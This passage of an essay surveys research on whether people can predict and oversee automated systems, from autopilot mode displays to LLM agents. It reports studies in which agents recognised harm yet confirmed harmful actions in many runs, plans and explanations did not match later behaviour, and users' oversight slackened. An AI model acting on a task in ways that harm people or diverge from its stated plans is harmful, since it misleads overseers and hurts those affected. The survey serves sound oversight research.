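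The design may also create an ambiguity when the controller receives no question. There may be no problem, or the system may have found one but not asked because it rated the controller as too busy. The controller can't tell which until the aircraft turns left. A short note that the system is about to use its second choice would distinguish the two cases, but it would give a busy controller another message to read.

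Nylin and colleagues hope that operators who can count on being consulted won't have to monitor the automation continuously to foresee what it will do. But this works only if the automation detects that it has reached a limit. If it assesses its situation wrongly, as MCAS did, nothing will prompt it to consult them.

### Predictability as a design criterion

One of the fourteen design heuristics in Jalaeian and colleagues' December 2025 paper addresses this problem. Displays must let people see when the automation's model of the world is wrong, even if the automation hasn't detected the error. For example, the display should show the data the automation is using alongside other available data. In the 737 MAX, this would have meant showing both angle-of-attack readings and which one MCAS was using.

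Two other heuristics are closer to Wiener's question. One is that displays should show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which the system will change modes. Many FMAs don't show those conditions. The other is that users should be able to "reasonably predict" the system's future actions. For Jalaeian and colleagues, this includes predicting what inputs the system will receive and how it will respond. They warn that people may not have time to recover from a surprise when work is moving fast.

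They also advise designers to interrupt people as little as possible, which limits how far a system can go in announcing its next action. They consider any technology that filters information or draws conclusions at least moderately assertive, and warn that it can seriously harm people's performance when it is misleading. That would include a predicted flight path, so a designer who follows one heuristic may have to compromise on another.

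The heuristics are based on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback. Eight practitioners first used them to assess five designs. After a revision, another 13 practitioners each assessed two technologies, rating every heuristic from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied") and explaining their scores. The feedback helped make the heuristics clearer and more practical, but neither round tested whether users of a highly rated display make better predictions. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

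"Reasonably" also doesn't specify how many people have to be right, or how early. For the level-off, a designer could require that, at least 5 seconds before capture begins, 95 per cent of pilots correctly state what the aircraft will do. Reviewers who try out a display for an hour could easily give it a 5 for predictability without ever turning the vertical speed wheel during a capture. A model checker would find that case, but only a test with pilots could show whether they answer correctly in time.

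## Can people predict systems that learn or plan?

A model checker can search an autopilot's logic because engineers wrote that logic down as a finite set of modes. Nobody has written such a list for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Developers train it on large amounts of text, and its response depends on everything in its input. AI agents use these models to carry out whole tasks, such as writing software or sending email. An agent with wide permissions has the combination of authority and autonomy that worried Dekker and Woods, and its user has less information than a pilot does for predicting what the system will do next.

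### What changes without a list of modes

The autopilot that Sherry and colleagues described had at most 324 combinations of outputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word instructions, and a small change in wording may change the response. Analysts therefore can't compare a complete model of the machine with the user's mental model, and instructors can't teach every state.

What users learn about a model may also become outdated. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) cites research in which the same instructions produced different behaviour in different versions of a model. After an update, a user who knew the old version well may have to test the new one from the beginning.

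Agents also plan during the task. A flight management system follows the route a pilot has programmed, but an agent receives a goal, works out the steps and may revise them after each result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, describes users' understanding of what such an agent can and will do as inherently incomplete. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt. Some gave the agent only the first step, intending to supply the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

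Timed prediction tests like the one for the level-off still work, because they require only that someone observe what the system does. But a learned system may act differently in identical situations. If an agent sends a draft without asking in 70 of 100 identical runs, a person who always predicts that it will do so will be right 70 per cent of the time, and nobody with the same information can do better. Experimenters should therefore run each situation many times and compare people's scores with the best score possible.

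### Predicting a language model's answers

Most of the experiments concern single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

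Their framework shows how a more capable model can give its user worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the first only for arithmetic and get every answer right, but trust the second with all three subjects and, with equal numbers of questions in each, get a third of the answers wrong. In their data, larger models could do worse than smaller ones when the stakes were high, because people became overconfident after a short interaction.

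That study measured only whether people expected a correct answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, introduced a test of whether people can predict the answer itself, called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts its answer to a related question. If the explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, the person will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the person, even though the first answer was correct.

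Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with 28 people and GPT-4, by then an old model, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The table shows some of the results, each based on 100 questions.

| How the follow-up question differed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
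|---|---|---|
| A different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| A reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |

The explanations raised people's accuracy over all seven kinds of question only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than a coin toss. Some participants changed a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

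Hong and Roth also used language models as judges in place of people. Explanations improved accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time. Designers who test explanations on a language model may therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help a human operator.

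### Predicting an agent's next move

Explanations helped more in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-nine students watched an agent in a simulated search and rescue mission and predicted its next move. The researchers approximated the agent's behaviour with a decision tree, and a language model put the relevant branch into words. These explanations raised the odds of a right prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation. If half the predictions were right without an explanation, about 80 per cent would be right with one.

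The odds were 14 times higher than with explanations that a language model wrote from raw samples of the agent's behaviour. Together, the two ratios suggest that these weaker explanations were worse than no explanation. Participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

The agents in this study apparently followed a few hand-written strategies, such as clearing rubble before exploring further. A small decision tree can capture such rules, but it may not capture the behaviour of an agent that works across someone's files and email. The method also had trouble when an agent was about to finish clearing rubble or reach a room. In a separate test, a language model used the explanations to predict the agent's next action at those points. Under one strategy, the model was right only 40 per cent of the time, because the explanation covered the current goal but not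 what the agent would do next.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people saw three complete runs by an agent and the first 19 actions of another run, then predicted the next five. Experimenters could use this design to test lead time by adding a deadline and measuring how many steps ahead people can predict.

People also have trouble predicting the general character of a system they have configured themselves. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. However, the researchers compared the predictions with scores taken from the model's internal activity, not from its written replies, and these scores were a weak measure of some traits. One group saw a chart of the scores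 before chatting, which increased their trust but did not lead them to revise their instructions more often. They had already made their predictions, so the study can't show whether the chart would have made those predictions more accurate.

### The time budget of an AI agent

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its software-writing agent. In each turn, the agent works until it stops or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Anthropic found that these turns had become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

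Suppose such an agent takes an action every 5 seconds, and one action in a thousand is harmful.

| | 45-second turn | 45-minute turn |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9 | 540 |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 0.9% | 42% |
| Chance that a user who is right about 99% of actions predicts the whole turn correctly | 91% | 0.4% |

People can feasibly predict every action a system will take in a short turn, but not in a long one. Watching for the harmful action is also hard. Sellen and Horvitz's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* applies lessons from aviation to AI and cites a classic study in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

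For a single action, such as sending an email, the time window (AOTW) runs from when the agent shows what it is about to do until it does it. If the agent sends the email one second later and the user needs 8 seconds to read and stop it, the user will always be late. But software can usually pause, unlike an aircraft in flight. If the agent waits for approval, the window lasts as long as the user likes and the probability of a late response (PFtC) falls to zero, though the user may still approve the wrong thing. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends asking for confirmation before irreversible actions.

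These pauses take up human attention. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If each stopped once an hour for a 30-second check, 250 people would have to do nothing but check them. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Users seem to save effort by checking less. According to jc-aiwiki, new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt it almost twice as often as new users. In Barshi's terms, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

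Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to The Greek Courier's reprint of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That is a good sign, but users may also intervene less because they notice less. In preliminary work for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), including interviews, 12 people could describe how their oversight of AI had slackened, but they had not necessarily recognised this at the time.

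### Stated plans as a display of intent

Many agents print a plan or their reasoning before they act. Like a predicted flight path, this could show the user an error before it has consequences. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people corrected the plans of a group of agents so that the group would reach the right answer. Their sessions took 70 to 171 minutes, including training and questionnaires, so this kind of control suits tasks that aren't urgent.

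An aircraft's predicted path comes from the same data and rules that steer the aircraft, but a language model's plan is text, and nothing guarantees that the model's later actions will follow it. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of matching the plan, all the steps in a ten-step plan will match about 60 per cent of the time.

How well a model's statements match its later output depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo explain how it summarised news or gave medical advice, then gave it similar cases in which the explanation should still apply. Of the elements the explanation led readers to expect, 81 to 89 per cent appeared in the new news summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent appeared in the new medical advice. When the researchers included the explanation in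 the model's input, all the expected elements appeared. Designers might make a plan more reliable by keeping the approved version in the agent's input while it works, though the experiment tested single responses, not long tasks.

Reasoning that mentions a danger, such as "this would hurt the customer", is a particularly poor sign that an agent will stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, on tasks where some of the information showed that the action would harm someone. In three test conditions, the agent had to open the page with this information to do the task. A DeepSeek model received the page in every run, yet it confirmed the harmful action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs. Across the experiments, agents generally recognised the harm, but recognising it did not reliably stop them.

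### Predicting limits

Users may not need to know an agent's next action if they know what it won't do and when it will stop and ask. If the agent in the 45-minute turn asks before 90 per cent of its harmful actions and the user always answers correctly, the chance that the agent takes a harmful action falls from 42 to about 5 per cent. But if it also asks before 5 per cent of its harmless actions, it will interrupt the user 27 times, or once every 100 seconds.

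Claude Code stops for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, but this doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments. In *SEAM*, whether agents stopped when they should have depended on where the warning was. When it was in an email they didn't have to open, agents almost never opened it, and more than 90 per cent of runs ended in harm. In the nine runs where an agent did open the email, it stopped in eight. A tester who had put the warning on a page the agent had to open would have greatly overestimated how safe the agents were.

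The timing of a refusal can also surprise the user. Even when users had stated the harm in their instructions, no agent refused immediately. Agents opened the relevant item and form, and stopped only once the page confirmed what the user had told them. Someone who expected a refusal at the start might reasonably conclude, after seeing the agent begin the task, that it would finish.

Asking a model in advance what it will do helps in clear cases. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse various requests. They distinguished well between requests they would refuse and those they would answer, but this ability fell by 40 to 75 per cent near the boundary. For well-calibrated models, high-confidence predictions were right 98.3 per cent of the time. The paper suggests trusting high-confidence predictions and sending uncertain cases to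 a person, which assumes that someone has checked the model's calibration.

### Should tested limits replace foresight?

Some would conclude that developers should test and enforce limits instead of relying on operators to anticipate what a system will do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that the jumper reliably clears two metres and fails above that helps predict the next jump more than knowing that 85 per cent of past attempts succeeded.

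The number of actions agents take supports this view. If 30,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and one action in a million is harmful, there will be 30 harmful actions a day, and no group of people can foresee them by reading all 30 million. Agents are also much easier to test than pilots, because developers can run an agent 3,000 times in a staged situation without it learning from earlier runs what the test is about.

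The most dependable limits are those that other software enforces. An agent without access to an email account can't send email, even if it plans to, as long as the restriction works. Methods that fail on the model itself also work on these limits. If a system has ten kinds of action and each is allowed, blocked or subject to approval, a model checker can search all 59,049 possible settings.

But tests have the same weakness here as in the cockpit, because they cover only the situations someone thought of. The paper with the high-jump comparison notes that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict how AI systems perform in real use. An update may also invalidate earlier results. Permission to send email covers harmless and disastrous messages alike, so someone still has to foresee which actions need a pause. People can do that before the task begins, when they have time to think,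 and this uses their foresight better than asking them to guess the next of 540 actions.

### What oversight rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI applications that affect safety, health or fundamental rights (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

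Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The conditions include no time limit, but an overseer with the means and the knowledge still has to act before the harm occurs. Aviation rules address time more directly. The FAA specifies recognition times for autopilot faults, and a pending requirement from Congress calls for realistic assumptions about pilots' responses.

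People who are required to check an AI system's work may not have time to check all of it. Faas and colleagues told small groups of psychologists and computer scientists that university regulations required a person to oversee an AI system that graded tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for errors where they knew the system was weak and focusing on borderline cases.
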